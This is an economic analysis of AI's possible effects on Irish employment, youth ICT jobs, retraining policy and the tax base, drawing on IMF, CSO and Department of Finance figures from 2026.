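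In July 2026 the department published research on how a plunge in American stock markets would affect Ireland. The Irish Times' *Ireland faces lower employment and weaker growth if AI bubble bursts* (2026) reported that demand would fall, the economy would grow more slowly and fewer people would be in work.

A fall in demand is the easiest part of the risk to reverse, because customers come back when the economy recovers. A multinational that has closed its Irish office to save money may not come back. Such closures are hard to predict with a simulation that starts from share prices, because they depend on a few companies' boards.

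### Jobs lost because AI works, and because it doesn't pay

The Irish Examiner reported O'Toole's view that technology companies in Ireland might employ fewer people even if their AI investments succeeded, because they could use the technology to replace labour.

A hypothetical company with 1,000 staff in Ireland might cut 200 jobs whether its AI investments succeed or fail. If they succeed, it might serve more customers with the remaining 800 people, make larger profits and pay more tax. If they fail, its sales, profits and tax payments would fall. The people who leave are in much the same position either way, at least at first, but the state has more money to help them if the investments succeed and less if they fail.

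Economists can try to tell the cases apart by looking at output. Rising output with falling employment suggests that AI or some other improvement is replacing workers. If both fall, weak demand or a financial squeeze is more likely. This test is unreliable in Ireland because multinationals can change their recorded Irish output by moving profits and intellectual property between countries, even if nobody works differently. A job loss also fits neither case if a company cuts staff to fund data centres before anyone knows whether the investment will pay off.

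AI shares could crash even if the technology works well. Competition could make good AI so cheap that AI companies can't cover their costs, and their investors would lose money. The low price would also encourage banks, insurers and law firms to use more AI. Ireland could then lose jobs at technology multinationals that were losing money on AI, as well as in other offices that were using AI for more of their work. The IMF staff list an AI correction and an AI acceleration as separate risks, but they could happen together.

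## What has happened to Irish employment so far

Employment in Ireland reached a record high in 2026, but the number of people under 30 working in ICT fell by more than a third between early 2023 and early 2026. The Department of Finance suspects that AI is part of the reason. The end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom could have produced much the same pattern, and the figures published so far don't separate the two possible causes.

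### Growth by sector and age

The Department of Finance (2026) reported its first findings in February, saying that AI "may be beginning to influence employment patterns", particularly among younger workers and in highly digitised sectors. Hrynczuk presented newer figures in May. Both sets of findings sort Irish sectors by their risk from AI, based on how exposed their jobs are to AI and how much it could complement them.

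*Entry-level tech and finance workers in Ireland are losing their jobs* (Munis, 2026) lists technology, finance, insurance, real estate, law, accounting, defence and retail in the high-risk group. The low-risk group includes construction and health care.

The table gives Hrynczuk's figures for the change in average employment between the year to March 2024 and the year to March 2026.

| Sectors | All ages | Ages 15–29 |
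|---|---|---|
| High risk | +1.5% | −4.3% |
| Medium risk | +6.6% | +7.3% |
| Low risk | +5.0% | +5.2% |
| Whole economy | +4.5% | +2.4% |

Youth employment grew slightly faster than average in the medium- and low-risk sectors, and its overall growth was weaker only because of the high-risk group. This is the best evidence in the department's favour, because it counts against the obvious alternative explanation, that a general economic slowdown hit young people first. The CSO's *Employment Trends in Ireland* (2026) confirms that youth employment is more sensitive to the economic cycle, but a general slowdown should have held young people back in the other sectors too.

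The high-risk group includes retail, which weakens the evidence somewhat. Many young people work part-time in shops while they study, so the 4.3% fall combines student shop workers with graduates in software companies. A supermarket that cut its Saturday staff because of self-service checkouts would add to the fall.

The February study had found a much smaller fall. Employment of 15- to 29-year-olds in the at-risk sectors dropped by 1% between 2023 and 2025, according to Reuters. The May figure covers more of the winter of 2025–26, when employment fell more in ICT than in any other sector. The CSO reported this for the last quarter of 2025, and RTÉ's *Increase in unemployment amid drop in tech jobs* (2026) reported it for the first quarter of 2026.

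### Fewer young people in technology

Hrynczuk's slides also track ICT employment by age. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, it fell by 37.5% among people aged 15 to 29, but rose by 8.3% among those aged 30 to 59 and by 1.3% among those aged 60 and over. Employment across the whole sector fell by 1.6%.

That is almost double the 20% fall that press reports cited from the February study. Both figures could be right, because the index compares two single quarters three years apart, while the earlier figure covers 2023 to 2025.

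Estimates for a single quarter are also noisy. The CSO samples 32,500 households for its Labour Force Survey, and young ICT workers make up only about 1% of all workers, so the estimate for them is probably based on a few hundred people. Chance alone could move it by 10% in either direction. The CSO (2026) also began using a new classification of industries in the first quarter of 2026, so the last point on the chart may not cover quite the same jobs as the first. The fall is too large to be explained by these problems alone, but the 37.5% figure is approximate.

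A fall of this size can happen without anyone losing a job. Suppose a company has 100 employees of each age from 22 to 29, or 800 in all. If it hires nobody under 30 for three years and nobody leaves, 300 of them will turn 30 and the number under 30 will fall to 500. That is a drop of 37.5%, the same as in the chart.

Most of the decline in the number of Irish ICT workers under 30 could be due to workers turning 30 while too few recruits arrived to replace them, although firms still hired some people and some workers left. The index values are consistent with each other only if about a fifth of ICT workers were under 30 in early 2023. For every 100 people in the sector at that time, about 21 were under 30, and by early 2026 that number had fallen to about 13. Over the same period, the number aged 30 to 59 rose from roughly 74 to 80.

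The department came to a similar view in its February study, which Munis quotes as saying that AI-related changes had come mainly through hiring rather than the displacement of existing workers. The headline of the same article says almost the opposite, that entry-level workers "are losing their jobs thanks to AI".

### The figures since then

ICT employed 180,600 people in the third quarter of 2025, 8,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to The Irish Times' *Unemployment rate hits four-year high in latest CSO Labour Force Survey* (2025). Two more weak quarters followed. By the second quarter of 2026, the largest fall had shifted from ICT to professional, scientific and technical services, where Fox (2026), in *Number of people employed increased by 21,000 in Q2 2026*, reported that employment was down by over 8% on the year.

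These services include law and accountancy, both in the department's high-risk group, so a fall there is to be expected if AI is spreading from software to other office work. However, the CSO's *Earnings and Labour Costs Q2 2026 (Final) Q3 2026 (Preliminary Estimates)* (2026) puts the vacancy rate in professional services at 3.3% at the end of September, against 1.2% for the whole economy. Employers who had handed their work to AI would not normally be trying to fill so many posts, although they might want experienced people rather than beginners.

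The national figures worsened in the first half of 2026 and then improved. In the second quarter 151,000 people were unemployed, 7.2% more than a year before, according to the INOU's *Labour Force Survey, Quarter 2 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the national organisation for unemployed people. In the third quarter unemployment was almost unchanged from the second but 3.1% lower than a year earlier. The Central Statistics Office (CSO) found that a record 75.4% of working-age people had a job, just above the previous high of 75.3% in 2024. Tax records also show improvement, with the number of employees up 2.4% in the year to September, according to the CSO's *Monthly Estimates of Payroll Employees using Administrative Data September 2026* (2026).

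Munis reported that unemployment among 15- to 24-year-olds had been rising since the third quarter of 2024 and had nearly reached 12% by February 2026. The CSO's *Monthly Unemployment November 2026* (2026) gives a November rate of 11.7%, compared with 3.6% for people aged 25 to 74. Youth unemployment seems to have levelled off, though the November rates are forecasts that the CSO may revise.

That is evidence against a general collapse in young people's prospects, but it is much weaker evidence about graduates. Someone with a computer science degree who takes a job in a café counts as employed, and someone who emigrates drops out of the figures. Many of the unemployed in this age group are students looking for part-time work, which has little to do with whether a bank is recruiting trainees.

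Women are much more exposed to AI than men, so if AI were already putting many people out of work, women's unemployment should be rising faster than men's. It did for a while, and in the second quarter the rate for women was 5.2%, up 0.7 percentage points in a year. But by November it was 4.6%, only 0.1 points higher than a year before and slightly below the rate for men. This is weak evidence against an effect, because women are also more likely to work in health and education, which may have protected them.

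### Vacancies and hiring

The national vacancy rate fell by 0.2 percentage points in the year to September 2026. With about 2.6 million employees, that is roughly 5,000 fewer unfilled posts. Average weekly earnings rose in all 13 sectors the CSO tracks, including ICT. Rising pay usually suggests that employers still want workers, but average pay also rises when a company stops recruiting juniors, because the remaining staff are better paid.

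Other figures seem to rule out a general hiring freeze. The CSO's *Labour Market Churn Q3 2026* (2026) reported 328,120 hirings in the third quarter, 11% more than a year earlier, and a 16.5% increase in new jobs. However, the CSO warns that both totals were affected by health employers reorganising their payrolls during the quarter. If a nurse's post moves to a different legal employer, tax records can show a departure and a new hire even though the nurse is still on the same ward. More reassuringly, the number of people who stayed in their jobs rose by 3.6%, and the reorganisation would, if anything, have lowered that number.

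People often cite job advertisements as a sign that AI is creating work in Ireland. In November 2025, about 11% of Irish job postings on Indeed mentioned AI, roughly three times the share in the United States or Europe. Smyth found that AI jobs and AI use in Ireland had more than doubled since 2023.

But the share of job advertisements that mention AI can rise while the number of openings falls. If a firm that used to advertise for ten junior developers now advertises for one developer who can supervise AI, the share of its advertisements that mention AI goes from zero to 100%, even though it has nine fewer openings. The department's figure shows that employers want people who can use AI, but it can't show whether they want more people overall.

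### Meta and Oracle

The cuts at Meta (20% of its Irish staff, about 350 people) and Oracle (about 150) are weak evidence that the IMF's warning is coming true, because it is hard to tell from a redundancy notice why the jobs were cut.

Consider another invented company, which cuts 350 jobs:

- 50 of the people checked advertisements for breaches of the rules, and software now does the checking. AI has displaced them.
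- 200 come from every department, because head office wants to spend less on salaries and more on data centres. AI is the reason for these cuts, but it hasn't taken over the work. The remaining staff do it, or nobody does.
- 100 worked on a product that the company is closing, or belonged to a team that is moving abroad. They would have gone even if nobody had invented chatbots.

Only the first 50 lost their jobs in the way that research on exposure is meant to anticipate, though a newspaper could call all 350 "AI job cuts". If investors later lose patience with AI, the company might rehire some of the 200 but probably not the 50.

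Meta and Oracle are both spending heavily on data centres, so they seem more likely than most Irish employers to be cutting staff to pay for AI. A round 20% looks more like a budget target than a count of the jobs that software could do, but I wouldn't put much weight on the number because it may have been rounded for the press.

More detail about the cuts would help show whether AI caused them. If Meta reduced its staff by a similar share in every country, the decision had little to do with the work its Irish employees do. If it soon advertised the same roles in a cheaper city, it was moving the work rather than automating it. Companies' own explanations are less useful, since executives may credit AI to impress investors or avoid mentioning it so as not to alarm staff.

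Together the two cuts come to about 0.3% of ICT employment, which is too small a change for the Labour Force Survey to detect even if AI caused all of the job losses.

### Explanations other than AI

Over-hiring during the pandemic is the most serious alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in young people's share of ICT jobs. The Department of Finance says that employment growth has slowed after an "exceptionally strong post-pandemic expansion". Technology companies recruited heavily in 2021 and 2022, and a graduate who joined at 26 had turned 30 by 2026. Hrynczuk's chart starts in early 2023, just after that boom and a few months after the release of ChatGPT, so either over-hiring or AI would produce a decline from the first point. A chart starting in 2018 would be more informative. Over-hiring may be enough to explain the fall if the share has merely returned to its pre-pandemic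 level, but not if it is now well below that level.

Higher interest rates are a less convincing explanation, at least for the later part of the decline. The European Central Bank raised rates sharply in 2022 and 2023, which made investors less willing to fund companies that were growing at a loss, but it began cutting them in June 2024. Youth employment in the high-risk sectors still looked worse in the May 2026 figures than in February's. American parent companies respond more to American rates, which stayed high for longer, so higher rates can't be ruled out entirely.

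Weak demand within Ireland can't be the main cause either. The employers' group Ibec's *The impact of AI on the labour market is still not clear* (2026) forecast that domestic demand would grow by 3.3% in 2026, and reported €6 billion of spending on ICT equipment and software in 12 months. But many technology workers in Dublin serve customers abroad, so a fall in sales there could reduce employment in Ireland even if local spending did not fall.

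A few multinationals may also have changed where they recruit. Non-Irish nationals accounted for 61.4% of the growth in employees between 2019 and 2024, according to the CSO, and were particularly common in ICT. If a company starts hiring young engineers in Warsaw instead of bringing them to Dublin, young people's ICT employment in Ireland falls, even though graduates of Irish universities may find work as easily as before.

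First-choice applications for ICT degrees also fell, from 4,067 in 2023 to 3,265 in 2026, while applications overall rose. Hardly any of those applicants could have graduated by early 2026, so this drop can't explain the decline in employment so far. It will reduce the supply of young ICT workers later in the decade, which will make AI's effect on their employment harder to isolate.

As late as March 2025 the best models struggled with software tasks longer than about an hour, so earlier models are unlikely to have been doing the work of junior developers in 2023. Employers may have hired less because they expected AI to improve, even if it had not yet taken over the work. By the winter of 2025–26 the models were far more capable, which makes a direct effect much more plausible. The end of the hiring boom probably explains much of the early fall and AI a growing part of the later one, but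 no Irish data yet confirm this.

### Is it only the young?

The Irish Times' *Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact* (2026) reported on 1 December that a conference on the future of work had heard of data suggesting roughly equal harm to mature and young workers, rather than harm mainly to the young. Barbara Gerstenberger of Eurofound, the EU agency that researches working conditions, said that hiring patterns had changed in the sectors that had incorporated AI most effectively.

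The department's figures up to March 2026 show that young workers in high-risk sectors fared worse than older ones. Employment of people under 30 in those sectors fell by 4.3%, while employment of older workers grew by about 3%, assuming that about a fifth of the workers there are under 30. That growth was still slower than in other sectors, where employment of older workers rose by about 5 to 6%. A slowdown that began with graduates may be spreading to more senior workers. Eurofound also studies Europe as a whole, where the pattern could differ from Ireland's.

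In October 2026, Georgieva said that AI had not visibly affected the job market. She was talking about the world economy, but Ireland's national totals are consistent with her remark. They are also consistent with a severe effect on a small group. If ICT employed about 180,000 people throughout, the fall in the index would mean about 14,000 fewer young workers. That is half a percent of Irish employment and about a quarter of the jobs the country added in a single year.

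The same article cites IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, where employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations fell by about 10% while demand grew for people who can use AI. Vacancies can fall long before employment does, because a company that stops recruiting keeps its existing staff. So Georgieva's statement about jobs and the finding about vacancies can both be right.

### Data that could separate the explanations

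The most useful test of AI's effect would compare occupations within the same company, because interest rates, past over-hiring and a fall in sales affect the whole firm. If a Dublin software company has cut its intake of junior programmers but still recruits as many junior staff for jobs that AI can't do, those causes become less plausible. Equal cuts to both groups would make AI a less plausible cause. The department's figures compare whole sectors, so they cannot be used to separate AI's effect from the others.

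Ireland already collects most of the data needed to see whether young workers were leaving ICT or simply turning 30. Payroll tax records cover nearly all employees and show when people join and leave a firm, but the CSO's release on them breaks the figures down by sector and company size, not by occupation, and does not give reasons for leaving. The Labour Force Survey records occupations. The CSO has matched the two sources for 2019 to 2022 to compare public and private pay. Extending that match to 2026 would let researchers follow the same people over time.

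Researchers would also need to know which firms had adopted AI, and when. If junior hiring fell soon after firms adopted AI, but did not fall at similar firms that had not yet adopted it, that would be strong evidence that AI was responsible. It would not be conclusive, because business troubles could lead a firm both to adopt AI and to stop hiring.

*The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) reports that participants at a Brussels workshop chose four indicators to watch: vacancies for junior staff, AI exposure and use by occupation, changes in how firms organise themselves, and labour's share of national income. Labour's share is a poor guide in Ireland, where multinationals can move profits in and out of the national accounts. The first two indicators are close to what the Irish debate lacks. Researchers can survey employers about how much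 they use AI, but the companies that sell it hold the most reliable records of use, and Goodger and Wierzbicka argue that researchers need a legal right to see them.

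## Preparing Irish workers

A country can be highly exposed to AI and still be well placed to adapt. Exposure depends on the work people do, while preparedness is how easily they can learn new skills and change jobs, and how well employers can use those skills. Two insurance clerks with the same exposure score have very different prospects if one has access to a good evening course and lives near firms that are hiring, and the other has neither advantage.

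IMF economists have tried to measure both, and Ireland scores high on both. In a January 2026 study, IMF staff ranked Ireland first among 24 countries for its capacity to supply the skills that employers increasingly want.

### How the skills ranking works

In *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched job advertisements for "new skills", meaning skills that employers rarely or never asked for in the early 2010s, such as using cloud computing platforms or analysing very large data sets. In advanced economies, about one in ten vacancies now lists at least one of them. More than half of the new skills are in information technology.

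Their Skill Readiness Index is the average of three scores, each converted to a common scale:

- *Graduates.* The share of young people with degrees in subjects that tend to produce new skills, in IT or in other fields.
- *Retraining.* The share of adults aged 25 to 65 who took part in job-related learning.
- *Basic skills.* Adults' results in the OECD's literacy and numeracy tests.

A country that scored 0.9 for graduates, 0.6 for retraining and 0.7 for basic skills would have an index of 0.73. The staff report on Ireland reproduces the ranking but shows IT and non-IT graduates separately, so its chart has four components.

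Ireland, Finland and Denmark came top in *Prepared to compete* (2026), a chart in the IMF's magazine that lists Ireland first. In Irish research, Smyth also ranks the country highly, placing it third in the EU for digital skills.

The graduate score is weaker evidence than it appears because Jaumotte and colleagues used figures for degrees awarded between 2013 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They also assumed that graduates in each subject have new skills in the same proportion as their American counterparts, without checking what Irish graduates can do. The retraining score counts how many people took part in learning, so half a day on a new payroll system counts as much as a year of night classes. Even with a high national score, a 55-year-old clerk who left school at 16 may have poor prospects.

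Jaumotte and colleagues also compared each country's supply of new skills with the likely demand for them, which they estimated from the jobs people do there. Among 36 countries, Ireland had the largest supply of graduates with new skills for the size of its young population, but ranked ninth for demand. Its surplus of supply over demand was the largest of any country in the comparison, with both measured relative to the United States. The researchers advise countries in this position to help companies use these skills through innovation incentives, easier business creation, export promotion and better access to finance.

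If these estimates are right, Ireland's weak point is employers' demand for new skills, and more training alone would add to a surplus of workers who have them. But the estimate of demand is based on American job advertisements and may not apply to Ireland. Irish advertisements on Indeed mention AI about three times as often as American ones, which would be surprising if Irish firms were slow to seek new skills.

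The supply may also shrink, because first-choice applications for ICT degrees fell by a fifth between 2023 and 2026. Most of this year's entrants will graduate around 2030, so the index won't reflect the change for years. Graduate numbers could fall by less than applications if the courses still fill.

The fall may not be bad news. School-leavers may be responding sensibly to technology companies recruiting fewer young people. Jaumotte and colleagues found that people with skills in developing AI mostly have backgrounds in computing, science and engineering, while people with skills in using it come from many more subjects. Fewer computing students would therefore mean fewer people who can build AI systems, but not necessarily fewer accountants or nurses who can work with them.

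### What the IMF advised

IMF staff urged Ireland to retrain workers, make it easier for them to change jobs, provide affordable housing and encourage innovation.

The case for retraining is that AI shifts demand towards advanced digital and analytical skills. IMF staff expect large productivity gains only if workers keep acquiring those skills. Workers also need to be able to change jobs because new work may appear in a different industry or town from the work AI replaces.

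Housing may limit workers' ability to move for a new job. A payroll clerk who loses a job in Sligo may find a vacancy in Dublin but no flat there that a clerk can afford. IMF staff already regard the housing shortage as a major obstacle to attracting talent, and the government plans 300,000 new homes between 2025 and 2030. Rent controls may add to the problem, since tenants who move can lose a protected rent. The staff recommend removing the controls to increase the supply of rented homes, although they don't connect that advice with AI.

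Home building also offers some of the alternative jobs. IMF staff think apprenticeships could ease the shortage of skilled construction workers, and the ESRI has suggested training some displaced workers for the same trades. This training would suit some people in their twenties better than, for example, a 58-year-old bookkeeper.

The advice on innovation follows from the skills ranking. If Ireland has more graduates with new skills than its firms can use, the firms need to develop more products and services that require those skills. Irish-owned companies are much less productive than the multinationals, and IMF staff fear that AI will widen the gap.

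The housing advice is the safest of the four, because Ireland needs more homes whether or not AI eliminates any jobs. The retraining advice depends much more on guesses about which jobs will remain.

### The government's reply, and the October budget

The government pointed the IMF to its National Digital and AI Strategy, published in early 2026, which contains 90 deliverables in seven policy areas and focuses on upskilling and reskilling. Officials also cited the National Skills Observatory, which analyses the labour market and looks for skills gaps, and a strategy for getting particular sectors to adopt AI, including small firms and the public sector.

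The adoption strategy fits Jaumotte and colleagues' view that employers are the bottleneck. It could also speed up displacement, because firms must adopt AI before they can replace workers with it. But slower adoption might not save those jobs for long if foreign competitors use AI to undercut Irish firms. According to The Irish Times' *Ireland creating AI jobs at up to three times pace* (2026), an August skills report warned that the gap in AI use between large and small companies could create a two-speed economy.

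The clearest new commitment came in the 2027 budget, which the government announced on 6 October. The government will spend €150 million over three years on reskilling and upskilling workers for AI, according to *Recruiters welcome Budget investment for AI skills* (Kitson, 2026). The money comes from the National Training Fund, into which employers pay 1% of their employees' earnings.

The table divides the €150 million among some of the groups it might help.

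| Group | People | Amount each, over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in work | 2,884,100 | €52 |
| Workers in exposed jobs with low complementarity | 865,000 | €173 |
| Workers displaced in the ESRI scenario | 202,000 | €743 |

If the money were divided among everyone at risk, it would buy each person little more than a short online course. Even €743 is far less than the cost of a year of full-time study. The fund would have to focus on a few tens of thousands of people to give them a realistic chance of changing occupation.

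The government could afford to spend more. The Employment and Recruitment Federation, which represents recruiters, puts the fund's surplus at around €1.8 billion, so the new programme uses about 8% of it. In August, The Irish Times' *Government hides behind ‘fiscal rules’ in holding back AI skills investment* (2026) put the unspent money at €2 billion and called the consequences of inaction "frightening".

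The fiscal rules are also a legitimate reason to limit spending from the fund, though. Money spent from the fund counts as public spending in that year, even if employers paid it in long ago. IMF staff want Ireland to retrain its workers, but also to avoid adding demand to an economy already running at full capacity. A government that spent the whole surplus in a year or two would follow the first piece of advice but ignore the second.

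The budget also funded a new AI Office, which will promote AI literacy, and the Local Enterprise Offices, which support small businesses, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Digital Business Ireland welcomes budget measures to support AI adoption*. A week later, The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026) reported that Micheál Martin, the Taoiseach (prime minister), would lead a committee of ministers on the regulation and impact of AI. The next day Martin announced a forum on AI in the workplace.

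By early December 2026, the government had a strategy, a budget and forums for discussing them. The €150 million is budgeted for 2027 and later years, so it is very unlikely to have paid for any retraining yet.

### Parties, unions and employers

The Social Democrats had called on the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, on the day of the IMF briefing to engage with the AI committee of the Oireachtas (the Irish parliament) and present "a coherent plan". Their enterprise spokesperson, Sinéad Gibney, who sits on the committee, said Burke had promised to help redundant workers find new jobs, but that no minister had explained how.

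The government already had its strategy by then, so this complaint applies most strongly to people who have just lost their jobs. The reply recorded in the staff report covers skills and AI adoption but mentions no specific help for these workers.

Trade union leaders have avoided predicting mass unemployment. Owen Reidy, general secretary of the Irish Congress of Trade Unions, wants workers to have a central role as workplaces change. The Irish Times' *Union boss set to warn politicians on hazard of mishandling artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Congress would raise concerns that "catastrophising" about job losses would undermine efforts to improve job quality. Presumably Congress worries that workers who expect to lose their jobs won't bargain over how AI monitors them or sets their workload.

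Kevin Callinan, who leads the public service union Fórsa, said the union was not "in outright opposition to" AI but wanted workers to benefit. According to The Irish Times' *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (2026), he complained that the Health Service Executive, which runs the public health service, had taken input from 30 organisations for its AI strategy, none of which represented workers.

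Employers mostly expect to reorganise work without cutting many jobs. Human resources managers do not foresee a "significant reduction" in employee numbers, and a quarter expect minimal impact on workplace structures, according to The Irish Times' *HR bosses predict AI will not cause ‘significant reduction’ in employee numbers* (2026). Maeve McElwee, a director of the employers' group Ibec, nonetheless said that AI and workforce transition were "front and centre" of their work. Even if the forecast is right, graduates could face worse prospects. A firm with 1,000 staff could cut its yearly trainee intake from 30 to ten without significantly reducing its workforce, at least for the first few years.

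The recruiters' federation wants the government to use the training fund for a National AI Academy, so that workers and employers have a single place to go. Its president, Siobhan Kinsella, fears that the €150 million will be spread across a dozen schemes that nobody has heard of. She also said that administration, customer service, finance and technology were changing fastest. Jobs in these fields would also have high exposure scores. The federation's members stand to gain from a better supply of trained candidates, but its argument for a simple scheme is good, particularly for small firms. Since February 2025, EU law has required employers that use AI to take steps to ensure their staff understand it, and Kinsella says most small firms don't know where to start.

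Fine Gael, one of the governing parties, is considering a "time-limited" tax credit for businesses that provide "meaningful AI training", according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026). Firms could easily claim the credit for training they would have provided anyway, and it would not help workers who have already lost their jobs. James Geoghegan, a Fine Gael member of parliament, has also proposed a citizens' assembly on AI's trade-offs.

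Ministers differ in emphasis. The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about 'displacement' in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026) reported Martin's statement that AI would not bring about "displacement" in the public service. The state can keep that promise because it is the employer, but it could still recruit fewer clerks as older ones retire. Niamh Smyth, the junior minister for AI (not the Smyth who wrote the skills paper), was blunter about the economy as a whole. In The Irish Times' *'AI Minister' Niamh Smyth* (2026), she said she was cautiously optimistic but that the technology would affect people because, in various areas, "it won't take as many humans".

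### Does retraining work?

Almost everyone in this debate recommends training, so it matters whether training gets displaced workers back into good jobs. The evidence is moderately encouraging. In 2018 the economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber pooled more than 200 studies of schemes to help unemployed people into work. On average the schemes made almost no difference at first, but had clearer benefits two to three years after they ended. Schemes that built skills produced larger gains than most.

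These programmes were mainly for unemployed people in general rather than office workers whose occupations were shrinking. Earlier waves of automation are a closer but less encouraging comparison. Jaumotte and colleagues note that workers in middle-skill jobs had few chances to move into the new, well-paid ones because they lacked the skills or were in the wrong industry or place. Governments often understood what had happened only afterwards.

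The pay premium for new skills also looks modest. In the United States and Britain, vacancies that ask for at least one new skill offer about 3 to 3.4% more. For an Irish customer services clerk on €27,000, that would be around €800 to €900 a year. That would help someone who stays in work, but it wouldn't make up for a year of unemployment.

Jaumotte and colleagues compared local labour markets in the United States and found that demand for new non-AI skills went with higher overall employment, while demand for AI skills so far has not. In occupations with high exposure to AI and low complementarity with it, employment was about 3.6% lower after five years in areas with greater demand for AI skills. There was no significant effect in exposed occupations with high complementarity.

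This supports the IMF's complementarity score, since the workers with at-risk scores were the ones who lost out. It also shows a limit of AI training. If a company in Cork teaches two of its ten administrators to use AI well, those two may earn more while the company needs fewer of the other eight. Training all ten would give each a better chance of keeping their job, but it wouldn't by itself create more jobs.

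Applying the same 3.6% to Ireland's 865,000 at-risk workers gives about 31,000 jobs, far fewer than in the ESRI scenario. This isn't a forecast, because to follow employment for five years, the researchers had to use AI skills that appeared in job advertisements before ChatGPT, when AI could do much less office work. They also cite contrary evidence from a French study, in which firms that adopted AI hired more people of various kinds, though rivals that lost business to those firms may have cut jobs.

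Retrained workers also need vacancies. At the end of September 2026, Irish employers had roughly 31,000 unfilled posts, or about one for every six or seven of the 202,000 people displaced in the ESRI scenario. This ratio overstates the shortage because posts open all the time, and employers hire several hundred thousand people in a quarter. But if all 202,000 people lost their jobs within a year, many would compete for the same openings, however good their courses were. The same losses spread over ten years would be much easier to absorb through retirement and normal turnover.

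### Training for a moving target

AI may next take over some of the skills that people are learning now. More than half of the new skills in the IMF research are in information technology. Yet Jaumotte and colleagues say that AI can already do many of the tasks of software developers and web designers more productively, and that its effect on demand for IT specialists is ambiguous. Ireland therefore ranks first in readiness partly because it has an abundance of people with skills whose future value is in doubt.

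In March 2025, the best AI models struggled with software tasks that take a skilled person more than about an hour. By November 2026, public models could complete some that take several days. A student who started a two-year programming course in March 2025 would still have had four months left. They would have learned useful things about how software works, but the junior job the course was meant to lead to might have changed or disappeared.

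The National Skills Observatory faces the same difficulty. It can find a shortage only after employers have started to report one, and colleges then need time to design a course and teach it. A three-year delay does little harm if the shortage is of plumbers, but a shortage of people with a particular AI skill may be over before the first class graduates. Georgieva lists prompt engineering, the craft of writing instructions for AI models, among the emerging roles, but better models could make that skill unnecessary.

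Fore (2026), in *IMF chief warns AI’s ‘slow-moving tsunami’ is coming*, reported that Georgieva wants governments to rethink education because workers can no longer learn one set of skills and rely on it for a whole career. On that view, short courses that people can repeat make more sense than a single long one. Training that employers help to design also makes more sense, because they notice earlier when a tool is out of date, but they have little reason to train people for jobs elsewhere.

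Literacy and numeracy should stay useful longer than knowledge of any particular program, because people need them to learn whatever comes next. But AI is also good at reading, writing and calculating, and jobs that depend on these skills rank high for exposure to it. A displaced worker may be safer taking a job that is hard to automate, such as construction or care work, even if it pays less.

### Taxes on pay and taxes on profits

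The state needs money to retrain people and support them while they look for work, but AI could reduce its tax revenue. Georgieva wrote in October 2026 that AI may raise growth but could also "reduce labor income, increase inequality, and erode the tax base". In Khabbazan's model for Ireland, income from capital likewise grows faster than income from labour.

The table uses the IMF staff's figures for Irish government revenue, as percentages of GDP.

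| | 2025 | 2031 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Social contributions | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Corporation tax | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| VAT | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| All revenue | 22.7 | 24.3 |

Income tax and social contributions, which come mostly from pay, made up 44% of state revenue in 2025, and corporation tax made up another 23%. IMF staff expect the share from income tax and social contributions to rise to 47% by 2031. Georgieva worries about this revenue from pay.

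An example with partly invented numbers shows how replacing workers with AI could reduce tax revenue. A multinational cuts its Irish wage bill by €10 million a year and spends €4 million on AI instead, so its profit rises by €6 million. If the state had been collecting 35% of the wage bill in income tax and social insurance, it loses €3.5 million. At 15%, the rate that large multinationals pay in Ireland, the extra profit brings in €0.9 million. The state is €2.6 million worse off, not counting any unemployment benefit it pays or the VAT it loses because the former employees spend less.

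To break even, the state would need taxable profits to rise by more than €23 million. That could happen in Ireland, because multinationals record profits there from sales worldwide. The company selling the AI might also have its European headquarters in Dublin and pay tax there. A country with high wages and few multinationals would have less chance of recovering the loss. But Ireland would then rely even more on a few companies, which could move their profits elsewhere or lose them if the AI boom collapses, and taxes on pay and on profits would then fall together.

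IMF staff want Ireland to raise more from income tax, VAT and local property tax, and to save more of its corporation tax. This would protect the state if the multinationals left. It offers less protection against AI, because income tax depends on people's pay and VAT on what they spend. Property tax is the safest of the three because it is still due when a homeowner loses a job, though the owner may then struggle to pay. The staff cite an estimate by the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council that higher property tax rates could raise about 1.1% of modified national income, or some €3.7 billion. That is a fifth of the corporation tax that activity in Ireland cannot explain.

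The government told IMF staff that broadening the tax base "could happen over time". The Council warned that October's €8.5 billion budget package would instead increase the state's reliance on "high-risk corporation tax", according to the Irish Times' *Watchdog says Budget 2027 puts finances on ‘worse trajectory’* (2026). In *Budget Debate*, a speech to parliament, the Taoiseach, Martin (2026), accepted that some revenues might be temporary. He defended the budget partly by pointing to another €1 billion that would go into the Future Ireland Fund, one of the state's two savings funds, in 2027.

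Georgieva also argues that tax systems should neither favour automation too much nor impede it. Taxes on pay favour automation because they make people more expensive to employ. The levy for the National Training Fund, which is meant to retrain workers who lose their jobs this way, is a very small tax of this kind. When an employer replaces a clerk on €27,000 with an AI system, the fund loses €270 a year.
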